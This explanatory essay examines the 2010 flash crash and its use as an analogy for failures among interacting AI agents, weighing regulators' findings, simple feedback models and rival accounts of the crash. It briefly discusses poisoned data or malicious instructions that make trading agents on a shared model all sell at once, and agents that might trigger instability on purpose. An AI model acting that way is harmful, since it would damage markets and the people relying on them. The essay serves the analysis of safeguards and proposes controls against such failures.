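# The 2010 flash crash as an analogy for interacting AI agents

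## What happened on May 6, 2010

The flash crash of May 6, 2010 was a sudden fall and recovery in US stock prices that lasted about half an hour. Shortly after 2:40 p.m. in New York, the main stock indices dropped 5 to 6 percent within minutes. By 3:00 p.m. most shares were trading near their earlier prices. "Flash crash" has since become a term for any fast, deep fall in prices that quickly reverses. Computer programs did much of the trading that afternoon, and they reacted to one another's orders faster than people could follow. Writers on AI risk and governance therefore use the crash as a precedent for what may happen among many interacting AI agents, which are systems that pursue a goal by taking actions themselves, with little human direction at each step.

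The US stock market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and the futures regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), investigated the crash. Their staffs issued preliminary findings on May 18, 2010 and final ones on September 30, and both are available on the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* page. The standard chronology comes from the September document, known as the SEC-CFTC report.

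### A nervous afternoon

Prices had been slipping since the morning, and investors feared that Greece would default on its debts. The CFTC and SEC's *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) describes the early trading as a "significant, but not extraordinary, down day".

The crash began in the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500, an index of 500 large US companies. A futures contract is an agreement to buy or sell something at a fixed price on a later date. One E-mini is worth $50 times the index, which was about $55,000 that afternoon. It lets an investor bet on the whole market, or insure against a fall in it, without trading shares in 500 companies. The E-mini trades only electronically and only on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME).

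The E-mini was short of liquidity that day, meaning the amount that traders can buy or sell at once without moving the price much. One measure of liquidity is the total value of the buy orders waiting on the exchange. A seller who wants to trade immediately must fill those orders, starting with the highest price and working down, so the fewer there are, the further each sale pushes the price down. By 2:30 p.m. the waiting buy orders in the E-mini had shrunk from nearly $6 billion in the early morning to $2.65 billion, a drop of 55 percent.

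### The order for 75,000 contracts

At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company started to sell 75,000 E-mini futures contracts worth about $4.1 billion. The regulators did not name the company, but press reports identified it as Waddell & Reed of Kansas. It owned many shares and sold the futures so that, if the market fell further, its gains on them would offset its losses on the shares.

The firm could not sell that many contracts in a single order. The exchange rejected any E-mini order above 2,000 contracts, and the average trade was for six. So the firm used a program, the sell algorithm, which fed small orders into the market at a target pace of 9 percent of the trading volume over the previous minute, "without regard to price or time". It had no instruction to slow down if the price dropped or to spread the sales over a minimum period, and it sold the whole order in about 20 minutes. On an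 earlier occasion, the same firm had combined manual trading with programs that did take price and time into account, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell.

The order was very large for a single trader but small compared with the market's total volume. According to the CFTC and SEC, an average of about 2.5 million E-mini contracts traded each day over the preceding 30 days, so the fund was selling about 3 percent of a normal day's volume. However, most of that volume comes from firms that buy contracts to resell them shortly afterwards, and a trader selling $4.1 billion in contracts needs buyers who will keep them.

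High-frequency traders (HFTs), firms whose programs buy and sell very often and hold only small positions for short times, were among the first buyers. An HFT typically buys from whoever wants to sell now and resells moments later, which is useful as long as another buyer arrives. HFTs as a group built up a net holding of about 3,300 contracts. Between 2:41 and 2:44 p.m., they sold about 2,000 of them to return to small positions, and so competed for buyers with the fund that had sold to them. The price of the E-mini fell about 3 percent in those four minutes.

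With few other buyers left, HFTs began trading mostly with each other. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13 to 2:45:27, they traded more than 27,000 contracts, 49 percent of all E-mini volume, but bought only about 200 more than they sold. The investigators called this "hot-potato" trading. Waiting buy orders fell to about $58 million, less than 1 percent of the morning's level, and the price fell a further 1.7 percent in those seconds.

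### The volume loop

The hot-potato trades mattered because the sell algorithm set its pace by trading volume alone. When HFTs resold contracts, volume rose and the algorithm sold faster, although the market had not yet absorbed the algorithm's earlier sales. HFTs bought some of the additional contracts and resold them too. This is a feedback loop, a process whose output returns as its input, so that a change can amplify itself.

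A simple calculation shows how strongly such a loop depends on the amount of reselling. The numbers are an illustration, and none of them is a measurement from the day. Suppose that all other trading runs at a constant B contracts a minute, and that traders resell each contract from the algorithm k times before it reaches someone who keeps it. If total volume in one minute is V, the algorithm sells 0.09 × V contracts in the next. Each of those accounts for one sale and k resales, so together they add 0.09 × (1 + k) × V to that minute's volume:

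V(next minute) = B + 0.09 × (1 + k) × V(this minute)

As long as 0.09 × (1 + k) is below 1, each round of extra volume is smaller than the round before, and the total levels off at B ÷ (1 − 0.09 × (1 + k)). Once it exceeds 1, each round is larger, and volume grows until the algorithm has nothing left to sell. The dividing line lies at 1 + k = 1 ÷ 0.09, or slightly more than ten resales per contract. With other trading at 10,000 contracts a minute and an order for 75,000, the results are these:

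| Resales per contract (k) | New volume from each unit of old volume | Level at which total volume settles | Minute in which the order is complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.09 | 1.1 times other trading | 76th |
| 4 | 0.45 | 1.8 times other trading | 47th |
| 9 | 0.90 | 10 times other trading | 16th, before volume has settled |
| 12 | 1.17 | None: it grows every minute | 10th |

The algorithm is identical in every row, but it takes more than an hour to sell the order with no resales and ten minutes with twelve. Whoever sets the 9 percent cannot tell from the program alone how long the sale will take, because k depends on what other firms' programs do.

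The model has no prices, assumes that all reselling takes place within the minute, and holds other trading constant, although it changed greatly on May 6. *What Happened on May 6th?* (2010), published four days after the crash by the exchange's owner, CME Group, shows that E-mini volume rose from 73,880 contracts in the five minutes from 2:30 p.m. to 276,094 in the five minutes from 2:45. If volume had stayed at its 2:30 level, 9 percent of it would have been about 1,330 contracts a minute, and the fund would have needed close to an hour to finish selling.

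It is harder to tell how much of the rise came from the loop, because many others were also selling. Between 2:32 and 2:45 p.m., the sell algorithm sold about 35,000 contracts. The investigators classed traders as "fundamental" if they wanted to change their holdings rather than just pass contracts along. Fundamental sellers, including the fund, sold more than 80,000 contracts net in that period, while fundamental buyers took only about 50,000. The fund's order was therefore less than half of the selling that needed a lasting buyer.

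### Five seconds without trading

At 2:45:28 p.m. CME's Stop Logic software halted trading in the E-mini. Stop Logic is a type of trading halt, or circuit breaker, a preset rule that stops trading when prices move too far or too fast. It guards against a chain reaction of stop-loss orders, which are standing instructions to sell if the price falls to a certain level. In a falling market, one such sale can push the price down to the level that triggers the next. When the software detects that waiting stop-loss orders would drive the price outside a fixed range, six index points for the E-mini, it suspends trading for a few seconds. Traders can still enter, change and cancel orders during the pause, but no order executes.

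On May 6 the pause lasted five seconds and began just after the E-mini reached its low for the day, 1,056 points. During the pause, some of the selling pressure eased and more buyers came in. When trading resumed at 2:45:33 p.m., the price steadied and then climbed. The sell algorithm kept selling into the rising market until about 2:51 p.m., which suggests that the fund's selling did damage only while buyers were scarce.

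CME Group, which had an obvious interest in the claim, credited the Stop Logic pause with "mustering liquidity". The regulators' more disinterested staffs also took it as a sign that pauses can work. The timing fits that explanation to the second, but this was one event, and buyers might have come in anyway because the price was more than 5 percent lower than a few minutes earlier. According to the CFTC and SEC, Stop Logic had also halted the E-mini several times during the financial crisis in the fall of 2008.

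The market-wide circuit breaker, which would have stopped all US stock trading, was not triggered. Regulators had introduced it after the crash of October 1987 and tied it to the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies. If the Dow fell 10 percent before 2:00 p.m., trading would halt for an hour, and if it did so between 2:00 and 2:30, for half an hour. From 2:30 onward, only a fall of at least 20 percent would halt trading. The late-afternoon exception was deliberate. The breaker had operated only once, on October 27, 1997, when it closed the market early over a 7 percent decline, and the authorities then rewrote the rule so that late falls would normally not change the closing time. At its lowest on May 6, the Dow was down 998.5 points, or about 9.2 percent, according to *Markets in historic intraday rout* (2010), a Reuters factbox. Because this was after 2:30, even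 a fall past 10 percent would not have stopped trading.

### From futures to shares

By then the fall had spread to the stock market through arbitrage, which means buying something where its price is low and simultaneously selling it, or a close equivalent, where its price is higher. When the E-mini dropped below the value of the 500 companies' shares, arbitrageurs bought E-minis and sold either the shares themselves or SPY, an exchange-traded fund (ETF) that holds the shares of the S&P 500 and trades like a share. These trades helped the futures market by supplying buyers, but they moved the selling pressure into shares. SPY fell about 3 percent in the same four minutes as the E-mini.

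The worst prices for individual shares came after the E-mini had started to recover. Many firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell shares had programmed their systems to pause when prices moved beyond set limits, so that staff could check the data. Each pause was a sensible precaution, but at about 2:45 p.m. a great many took effect at nearly the same time, and some shares had hardly any genuine buyers left.

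The quotes that remained were stub quotes. Exchanges required dealers called market makers to post both a buying and a selling price at all times, and a market maker who did not want to trade could comply by bidding one cent or offering to sell at $100,000. Many investors had entered market orders, which execute at whatever price is available, and stop-loss orders in shares became market orders once the price fell to their trigger. (In the E-mini, the exchange's rules gave every stop-loss order a price floor.) With the real bids gone, the market orders in shares executed against the stub quotes.

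At 2:46:10 p.m., the New York Stock Exchange switched shares of Accenture, a large consulting company, into a slow mode meant to let buyers gather. Orders flowed to other trading venues, which had no such mode and kept trading. According to the CME Group record, Accenture traded at one cent at 2:47:54. Fortune's *FAQ the stock markets insane drop explained* (2010) reports that the share had fallen from $41 on a small electronic exchange that could not attract any bids, and that it then returned to $40. Other stocks traded at erroneously high prices. The Christian Science Monitor's *Dow average sees biggest fall in 15 months* mentions Apple and Hewlett-Packard shares that changed hands at $100,000.

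Such prices were rare. The CFTC and SEC staffs calculated in May that about 86 percent of securities had a low for the day less than 10 percent away from their 2:40 p.m. price. ETFs fared much worse than ordinary shares and made up about 70 percent of the securities that fell by 60 percent or more. That evening the exchanges cancelled all trades made at prices at least 60 percent away from the 2:40 level, which came to more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities.

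### The trillion-dollar figure

Accounts of the crash often state that it wiped out $1 trillion. *The 10th Anniversary of the Flash Crash*, published by SIFMA, a securities industry trade association, describes that amount as "erased at one point". The number also appears in *Markets in historic intraday rout*, published on the day of the crash, where it refers to the Wilshire 5000, a very broad index of US shares. The index lost 8.51 percent between the opening of trading and the low at about 2:46 p.m., so the $1 trillion includes the whole slow decline of the morning and early afternoon.

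*Markets poised to retreat* (2010), a news report from later that May, gives a narrower figure of $862 billion in 20 minutes. Even this may be too high for the crash itself. If 8.51 percent of the market was worth $1 trillion, a fall of 5 to 6 percent was worth roughly $600 billion to $700 billion. All these figures measure the fall in the market value of shares at the lowest moment, and most of that fall had reversed within half an hour. The people who lost money had sold near the bottom, at prices not extreme enough for the exchanges to cancel the trades.

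### The regulators' lessons

In May the CFTC and SEC staffs found no evidence of a mistyped order, hacking or terrorism, although they could not yet rule these out. Their September report did not center on a malfunction either. Its first lesson was that in a stressed market, the automated execution of one large order can set off extreme price movements, especially if the program ignores price. The staffs added that the interaction between such programs and other automated trading strategies can quickly destroy liquidity, and that high volume, which the sell algorithm had relied on as a sign of liquidity, is an unreliable one when prices are moving fast. Later work disputes how much blame the fund and the HFTs deserve. *The Flash Crash*, a study of the E-mini's audit trail, concludes that HFTs traded as they had on the three previous days and did not cause the crash.

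Trouble in index futures spread to shares within minutes, and the exchanges had not coordinated their separate rules for slowing trade. The staffs' May findings recorded two opposing opinions about the New York exchange's slow mode. One was that it gathered buyers and softened the fall, and the other was that it sent orders to venues with fewer buyers and made the fall worse. Firms also did not know during the crash which trades the exchanges would later cancel. A firm that buys at a low price and immediately resells can take a heavy loss if only the purchase is cancelled, so firms had a reason to stay out when buyers were needed most.

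The staffs concluded that one firm's withdrawal does little harm, but that a liquidity crisis can follow when many firms withdraw together, each by its own rule. But they also found that halting the whole market can give people time to reconsider and programs time to reset. Stop Logic stopped buyers and sellers at the same moment and let both enter new orders before trading resumed, whereas the firms' own pauses removed buyers while sell orders kept coming.

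## The case that the crash foreshadows failures among AI agents

The philosopher Nick Bostrom drew lessons for AI from the flash crash in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He called the episode a digression, because the trading programs were not very intelligent and posed a different kind of threat from the book's subject, machines far more capable than people. But he thought it showed that simple components can interact in complicated ways that nobody expects. He also thought it showed that professionals can base a program's instructions on a normally sound assumption, such as that high volume means high liquidity, and that the program will keep following them after the assumption fails. Bostrom credited automation with helping to end the crash as well as to cause it. Stop Logic could act in time because its designers had foreseen that trouble might come too fast for people to respond.

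*Superintelligence* (2016), a reader's essay named after Bostrom's book, argues that the flash crash should replace the Terminator as people's metaphor for dangerous AI, since the trading programs did their damage without malice. Later writers have mostly used the crash as an analogy for large numbers of more ordinary agents rather than for Bostrom's single superintelligent machine.

The flash crash proves by example that a system can fail even when each program in it works. Estimating how often such failures will occur would also require knowing how many comparable systems ran without failing. Nor does the crash prove that AI agents resemble the trading programs of 2010 closely enough to fail in the same way, and each lesson that writers draw from it depends on a different resemblance.

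### Sound parts, unstable whole

Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) make the most developed version of the argument in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation with more than 40 contributors from universities, AI companies and research groups. They object that developers build and test AI systems in isolation, although the systems will soon interact with one another.

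They explain why this matters by treating a group of agents as a non-linear dynamical system. Such a system is a set of variables that change over time according to fixed equations, and "non-linear" means that a small change can have a disproportionately large effect later. If the agents do not learn, the variables are their actions and the state of their surroundings, and each agent's strategy is part of the equations. If they learn, their strategies also become variables and change with every round of interaction. Testing one agent alone leaves out most of the system's equations.

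On this view, a dynamical system can have a good equilibrium and still fail, because it may never reach it. An equilibrium is a state that no participant has a reason to leave, and game theorists usually look for one and ask whether it is good. Hammond and colleagues give the example of Q-learning, a standard method by which a program learns from rewards. Under modest conditions, a single Q-learning agent is guaranteed to find the best strategy, but several with partly conflicting interests can cycle forever. Other systems of learning agents become chaotic, so that tiny differences at the start lead to entirely different outcomes, and in some theoretical models chaos becomes the norm as the number of agents grows. Hammond and colleagues knew of no chaotic behavior in the frontier AI systems of early 2025, and most of the research they cite concerns small, abstract games.

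The flash crash is the paper's main real-world example of a feedback loop among autonomous agents. Case Study 10 notes that trading volume rose to almost eight times its level at the same time the day before. It attributes this rise to high-frequency traders, while accepting later findings that they contributed to the crash but did not cause it. It also repeats the overstated figure of $1 trillion.

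A simpler case shows the same mechanism with all its numbers visible. Chiodo and Müller (2025), in *The Problem of Algorithmic Collisions*, describe two booksellers on Amazon whose programs repriced the same biology book once a day in 2011. One program set its price at 0.9963 times the other's, presumably to be the cheapest. The other set its price at 1.270589 times the first, perhaps because its owner did not have the book and planned to buy the cheaper copy after making a sale. Each full cycle therefore multiplied the price by

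0.9963 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.266

and the book eventually cost $23,698,655.93. Both rules made commercial sense. Whether the price explodes depends only on whether their product exceeds 1, just as the volume loop on May 6 depended on the sell algorithm's 9 percent together with the number of resales. Neither seller could have found the problem by testing one program alone.

*Agentic AI Could Improve Everything or Cascade into Doom*, a column from November 2025, extends this to millions or billions of agents, "each doing exactly what it's meant to", whose combined behavior could cause something like a flash crash outside finance. The example of the booksellers makes it plausible that such loops can arise in ordinary commerce. It also shows that many of them will be harmless, because buyers can decline to pay $23 million for a book.

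### Faster than people can step in

The booksellers' programs raised prices in response to each other for weeks before one of the sellers noticed. Chiodo and Müller calculate that if the programs had repriced ten times a second, a $20 book would have passed $2 million in under five seconds. They also doubt that human supervision would have helped on May 6, because a trading firm might have taken longer to approve a response than the crash lasted.

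Hammond and colleagues argue that competition keeps firms from running their programs more slowly. A trader who waits for a person to approve each order loses business to one who does not, so every firm has a reason to remove human approval, even if all firms would be safer keeping it. They expect more instability wherever fast-moving agents become common, and point out that in some mathematical models a few fast elements can make a slow system shift abruptly. But they caution that it is unclear how well these models describe real cases.

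The crash fits the argument well, because the pause that ended the E-mini's fall was over before most people could have understood what was happening. For AI agents, the argument depends on whether their owners face similar pressure to act quickly. A shopping agent loses very little by taking an extra minute to choose an insurer, but an agent bidding for advertising space or electricity may lose the sale.

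Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, uses the crash as a precedent for "gradual loss of control", in which many smaller disruptions weaken a society until some event sets off a catastrophe. The market collapsed in minutes, but the move to automated high-frequency trading had taken years. Chin concludes that the steady spread of AI through a system people depend on can lead to disaster even without a sudden leap in AI capabilities.

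In Chin's main scenario, AI displaces workers until people can no longer pay for basic needs and lose their autonomy. Chin acknowledges that the crash killed no one and took away no one's autonomy, and assigns no probabilities to the scenario. The crash supports the claim that slow adoption can hide a weakness, but it gives little support to the idea of a permanent loss of control, since prices recovered within half an hour.

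### Many agents moving at once

A third concern is monoculture, in which many agents rely on the same few models or data and so tend to err or react together. Hammond and colleagues warn in a footnote to their case study that agents with similar strategies and closely related signals may all try to sell at once, and that the problem could become much worse if a few frontier models made the decisions for a vast number of seemingly different agents. Gary Gensler, then chair of the SEC, similarly told the *Financial Times* in October 2023 that a financial crisis caused by AI was almost unavoidable within about a decade unless regulators acted, because many institutions would come to rely on the same model or source of data.

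*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) cites the flash crash as a case in which algorithms with similar heuristics synchronized. This is only partly right, because the feedback loop in trading volume in the E-mini arose between programs with very different rules. The stock market is a better example, since firms there paused trading at nearly the same time.

Agents can also act alike without sharing a model. Chiodo and Müller imagine electricity companies that remotely switch on their customers' car chargers and appliances when demand is lowest. If every company calculates the same best moment, perhaps 2 a.m., the devices all start at once and may overload the grid. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) applies the idea to agents that decide when to share personal data and to content moderation systems, which could all make the same mistakes about what to remove. Its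 claim that correlated behavior among humans is always intentional is too strong, because depositors in a bank run act alike without agreeing to.

The most concrete scenario comes from Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, which the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government's industry department. They consider a market such as insurance or household energy, with a few sellers and a large population of AI agents that shop on behalf of consumers:

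1. One seller cuts its price slightly.
2. The agents all receive the same signal and switch to that seller.
3. The seller responds to the surge in demand by raising its price.
4. The agents move to the next seller, which is now the cheapest, and it raises its price too.
5. The agents keep hopping from seller to seller, and each move creates the signal for the next.

Much of the trouble comes from agents switching in unison, as a simple example shows. Its numbers are illustrative and do not come from Reid and colleagues. Suppose two electricity retailers each charge $94 a month plus $12 times their share of the market. With half the customers each, both charge $100. Retailer A then offers a brief $1 discount, and every customer's agent switches to A. Once A has the whole market, it charges $106, while B has no customers and offers $94. Every agent then switches to B, the two prices swap, and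 the cycle repeats. Each agent picks the cheaper offer, yet every customer pays $106 instead of the $100 they would pay if the market were evenly split.

Now suppose only a fraction s of the more expensive retailer's customers switch in each round. If that retailer has a share y of the market, it keeps y × (1 − s), and the other retailer, which now has the rest, becomes the more expensive one. The swings become steady when each retailer has the same share y on its turn as the more expensive one, so y = 1 − y × (1 − s), which gives y = 1 ÷ (2 − s).

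| Customers who switch in each round (s) | Share of the more expensive retailer (y) | Higher price | Lower price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | $106.00 | $94.00 |
| 50% | 67% | $102.00 | $98.00 |
| 25% | 57% | $100.86 | $99.14 |
| 10% | 53% | $100.32 | $99.68 |

The agents use the same rule in every row, and only the number acting together changes. Reid and colleagues propose a mandatory delay between an agent's decision and the resulting transaction, to slow and dampen such loops. In this model, the same delay for every agent would slow the cycle and give people time to notice it, but the swings would be just as large. The swings would shrink only if the delays varied between agents, so that fewer customers switched in each round.

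Monoculture also gives an attacker a single target. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) considers trading agents that all run on one shared model. A poisoned data feed, or a malicious instruction that works on the model, could make them all sell or withdraw their offers at once. Adding more agents on the same model increases what an attacker stands to gain without spreading the risk.

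*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), a survey of threats to interacting AI agents, reuses the case study from Hammond and colleagues, classing it under "cascade attacks". It adds that autonomous agents would probably exploit temporary imbalances more flexibly than trading algorithms do, and might trigger instability on purpose. The survey gives no example of an AI agent doing so. Chiodo and Müller attribute part of the crash to a human trader who placed large orders that he intended to cancel, which is a precedent of sorts.

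### Safeguards set in advance

If failures arise from interaction and unfold too fast for people, then the safeguards have to be in place beforehand and cover the system as a whole. Hammond and colleagues suggest that regulators could require:

- enforced pauses, or a return to earlier strategies, when a system's behavior crosses a set threshold
- staggered model updates, so that many agents do not change at the same moment
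- limits on the size and frequency of the updates that agents make as they learn
- limits on the number of agents that interact, through technical restrictions or a charge similar to congestion pricing

Proponents of the analogy cite the trading halt of May 6 as a model for the pauses they propose. Their other proposals are based on dynamical systems theory and don't correspond to anything that happened that day, so the crash is direct evidence only for the pauses.

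Chiodo and Müller are more concerned that nobody knows which algorithms are operating. They propose a public register of the most important systems, licenses for the people or companies that develop and deploy algorithms, and automatic shutoffs for programs whose behavior changes suddenly. To support this, they calculate how many pairs of systems would remain entirely unregulated. The number of possible pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of systems, so if regulators deal with 70 percent of the systems, only 9 percent of the pairs (30 percent of 30 percent) consist entirely of systems they have not reached.

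The calculation assumes that controlling one system in each pair is enough, and Chiodo and Müller say that one party with an effective shutoff can stop a harmful interaction. The booksellers' loop did end when one of them switched off the repricing. But the assumption did not hold in the stock market on May 6, when the firms' own pauses deepened the shortage of buyers.

Thresholds are also hard to choose. Chiodo and Müller's example is Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $460 million in 45 minutes on August 1, 2012, after a technician failed to copy new code to one of its servers. They suggest that a shutoff set at $1 million of trades per minute could have saved the company. But Knight was one of the largest traders in US shares, and a limit that low would probably have stopped it on an ordinary day. Bostrom's lesson from the same incident was that the market's circuit breakers responded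 to extreme prices but not extreme volumes.

Other proposals would limit agents in advance, before anything goes wrong. The law professor Jonathan Zittrain, who opened a 2024 essay in *The Atlantic* with the flash crash, wanted agents to have built-in limits on how long they run and how much they do, since people may start one and forget about it. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* recommends a hard cap on the total orders that all trading agents can place, along with a switch that stops them from acting in unison. A cap on each agent would not be enough, because a thousand agents can stay within their own limits and still sell too much together. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) rates academic designs for AI trading agents and finds that none includes the controls that market rules require.

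The UK Parliament's Treasury Committee has recommended AI-specific stress tests for the financial system by the end of 2026. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* supports the idea on the grounds that existing tools for financial stability focus on human failure rather than interactions between agents.

A system-wide control needs someone with the power to apply it. Every E-mini trade took place on a single exchange, which could stop them all at once. Reid and colleagues would give the equivalent job to the operator of a shared marketplace, who would monitor how many agents are switching together and respond in stages, first slowing transactions and then pausing them. They find no party with the authority to do this on the open internet, where agents from unrelated organizations meet without common rules and each organization can limit only its own agents.

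## The case that the crash is a poor guide to AI agents

Writers who reason from the flash crash to AI agents assume that interaction between programs caused much of the damage on May 6, and that AI agents resemble those programs in the ways that mattered. Trading records give some reason to doubt the first assumption. The second is questionable because an agent that can choose its own methods differs greatly from a program that follows one fixed rule.

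### Sixteen accounts that traded as usual

The most detailed evidence on who traded what comes from *The Flash Crash*, a paper by Andrei Kirilenko, Albert Kyle, Mehrdad Samadi and Tugkan Tuzun. All four had worked for the CFTC as employees or contractors. The final version appeared in the *Journal of Finance* in 2017. It uses records of every regular E-mini trade from May 3 to May 6, 2010, with the account numbers of buyer and seller, and covers more than 15,000 accounts.

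E-mini traders carry no official labels, so the researchers sorted accounts by how they traded from May 3 to 5. They classed accounts whose holdings stayed small relative to their trading volume as intermediaries, which buy in order to resell. They labeled the 16 most active intermediaries HFTs and the rest market makers. Accounts kept these labels on May 6 however they traded that day, so the method did not assume that HFTs would trade normally during the crash.

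The 16 HFTs together never held more than about 4,000 contracts on any of the four days, and the market makers never held more than 1,500, while the mutual fund wanted to sell 75,000. In the minutes before the trading halt, fundamental sellers sold about 34,000 contracts more than fundamental buyers bought, and other traders, many of them probably arbitrageurs, bought most of the difference. On this evidence, the crash looks like an old problem in which too few buyers could take on what others wanted to sell. Kirilenko likewise told the Senate Agriculture Committee that a large enough sell order can lead to a crash when market makers hold little.

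The researchers also tested whether HFTs reacted to prices differently while the market fell. For each second, they fitted this equation:

change in holdings = α + φ × (previous change in holdings) + δ × (previous holdings) + β₀ × (price change this second) + β₁ × (price change one second ago) + … + β₂₀ × (price change 20 seconds ago) + error

The coefficient β₀, for example, is the number of additional contracts that HFTs buy in a second when the price rises by one tick, the smallest possible step. If HFTs had panicked or switched strategy, the coefficients should have changed during the fall. Only one changed by a statistically significant amount, while the market makers' coefficients clearly changed.

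This is weaker evidence of normal behavior than it may seem, because the fall lasted less than 14 minutes and the test therefore had little data. In the 2014 version of *The Flash Crash*, β₀ is normally about 31 contracts, and the reported statistics imply that the estimate of its change during the fall has a margin of error of about 14 contracts either way. The test could therefore have missed HFTs reacting almost 50 percent more strongly than usual. The equation also accounts for only about 2 percent of the variation in their holdings.

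*The Flash Crash* changed its conclusion about high-frequency traders (HFTs) between versions. A May 2011 draft concluded that they did not trigger the crash but made it worse, and the 2014 version states that they "did not cause the Flash Crash, but contributed to it". The published paper makes neither claim. It concludes that HFTs did not significantly change how they managed their holdings, and it draws no causal inferences from its baseline comparison because prices and holdings influence each other.

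Hammond and colleagues' statement that HFTs contributed to the crash without causing it therefore fits the 2014 text better than the published one. The error is small, because the published paper still reports that HFTs sold shortly before the halt, as prices fell further. The paper does not clear them of blame, and citing it as proof that algorithms were either harmless or harmful goes equally far beyond its conclusion.

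### How an unchanged rule can do more damage

Even if every HFT had traded as usual, the market could still have failed because of how the programs interacted. The 2014 version of *The Flash Crash* proposes how this could happen. Suppose only 100 buy orders remain at a price of 1,000.00. HFTs sell to all 100 buyers and immediately offer to buy at 999.75, one tick lower. If the selling continues, they buy the contracts back at that price and make $12.50 on each, or $1,250 in total.

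In a calm market, this only moves the price a few milliseconds early. Under heavy selling, slower market makers repeatedly buy just before the price drops, so they hold smaller positions or leave the market. With fewer buy orders waiting, the price falls faster and HFTs find more opportunities to do the same, so the effect of their rule grows even though the rule doesn't change.

The trading records fit the first part of this story. On May 3 to 5, HFTs made about 34 percent of the purchases that executed immediately against a waiting sell order, but 58 percent of the last 100 contracts bought before a price rise. They showed the same pattern when selling. In *'Flash Crash'*, a summary for general readers, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2017) conclude from such timing that HFTs are not simply electronic versions of traditional market makers.

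On May 6, HFTs' share of these purchases fell from 58 percent to 39 percent as other traders made more of them. But prices rose three times as often as on the earlier days, so HFTs still made about twice as many as before. The researchers could not measure how much this cost market makers because the CFTC had closed academic access to the data. The second half of the loop, in which market makers retreat, therefore remains a hypothesis.

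A separate 2016 paper by Eric Aldrich, Joseph Grundfest and Gregory Laughlin, also called *The Flash Crash*, simulates a similar loop. Two fast traders follow the same rule, and a third trader, who buys and sells at random, represents everyone else. When the price has dropped at least two ticks over two steps, a fast trader sells to every buyer at the best available price and then offers to buy one tick lower. It does the reverse when the price rises. The researchers counted a move of more than 5 percent within about a minute as a crash, and ran each setting 100 times.

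| Chance that the random trader acts at each step | Runs that crashed | Runs that crashed with extra selling |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0% | 2% |
| 70% | 11% | 22% |
| 50% | 53% | 68% |
| 30% | 70% | 81% |
| 10% | 80% | 92% |
| 1% | 97% | 99% |

Removing other traders is enough to turn a stable market into one that almost always crashes, even though the fast traders never change their rule. The extra selling, which stands for the mutual fund's order, raises the risk further. This answers the objection in principle, but it does not show that the same thing happened on May 6, because Aldrich and his coauthors wrote the rule to represent traders who profit from rapid declines and do not claim that real HFTs followed it.

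### Rival causes

In another paper titled *The Flash Crash*, Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen blame the crash on a failure of the links between markets. They argue that when arbitrage breaks down, a large seller can reach only the buyers in one market. They estimate that arbitrage between the E-mini and SPY stopped working at about 2:44:27 p.m. and that prices came back into line about nine minutes later. At the widest gap, a trader could have bought E-minis for over 1 percent less than SPY was selling for.

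In INSEAD Knowledge's *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash*, Yueshen calls the mutual fund a victim of the crash, estimates that poor prices cost it between $98.6 million and $229.8 million, and treats the misaligned prices as an early warning. But the E-mini had been falling steeply since 2:41, so a breakdown at 2:44:27 explains the last plunge and the fund's losses better than it explains the start of the fall. The paper calls its evidence "suggestive".

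Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin found that signals were still passing between the markets during the breakdown. Until the halt, SPY orders on the Nasdaq exchange responded to E-mini price changes within 7 to 8 milliseconds. The researchers suspect that arbitrageurs passed up profitable trades because they had reached their risk limits after buying E-minis throughout the decline. If so, the link between the markets failed because many firms obeyed sensible limits at the same time, which is close to what the analogy's supporters fear.

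The same researchers found a fault in the public price feed. From 2:42:45 p.m., some SPY trades made outside the exchanges appeared in it late and without a label, so the feed jumped between current and old prices. Once the delay reached 90 seconds, the rules required a label and the confusion ended. Programs may have stopped trading because the current price was unclear, or the late reports may have been only a symptom of frantic trading. The researchers call these findings preliminary.

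If the feed did matter, the E-mini's five-second pause may have contributed less to the recovery. Aldrich and his coauthors found that prices kept falling after trading resumed and began to rise about 15 seconds later, when the late reports stopped. But CME Group's chronology places the E-mini's low just before the pause.

In 2015 the US government alleged that deliberate manipulation had also contributed to the crash, and charged Navinder Sarao, a futures trader in London. Sarao used a program to place large sell orders a few ticks above the market price, where they would probably not execute, and cancel them before they could. This is called spoofing, and it creates a false impression of supply. The CFTC alleged that his orders on May 6 were worth $170 million to more than $200 million and for a time made up 20 to 29 percent of all waiting sell orders. *New paper examines the details behind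 stock market 'flash crash'* (2016) gives his alleged profit that day as $850,000. Sarao later pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud.

Whether Sarao's orders helped cause the crash is a separate question. Using data from 34 trading days, Aldrich and his coauthors estimated that adding 2,400 sell orders, Sarao's typical amount, at the same distance from the market price as his would move the price by at most 0.0135 basis points (hundredths of a percent) over the next five seconds. In the crash, the price fell by about 500 basis points. Sarao had also spoofed on many other days without a crash. However, the estimate is an average over mostly ordinary days, so it cannot rule out that the orders set off a crash in an unusually fragile market. The researchers also concede that trading programs might have treated the orders as a warning and left the market.

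The objection would still be weak if Sarao had played a larger role. Orders that never execute can move prices only by changing what other traders do, so his spoofing could have caused a crash only through the reactions of other traders and their programs.

In all these accounts, selling on May 6 overwhelmed the available buyers in an already strained market, and no news explained the sudden fall. The accounts differ on why buyers were missing. Aldrich and his coauthors consider the SEC-CFTC report's explanation sufficient, while Yueshen maintains that the cause is still not understood. Nobody can rerun the day or inspect all the programs involved, so the dispute may never end. The crash is therefore reasonable evidence that interaction between programs can make a fall worse, but poor evidence that it can start one.

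### Sudden crashes without trading programs

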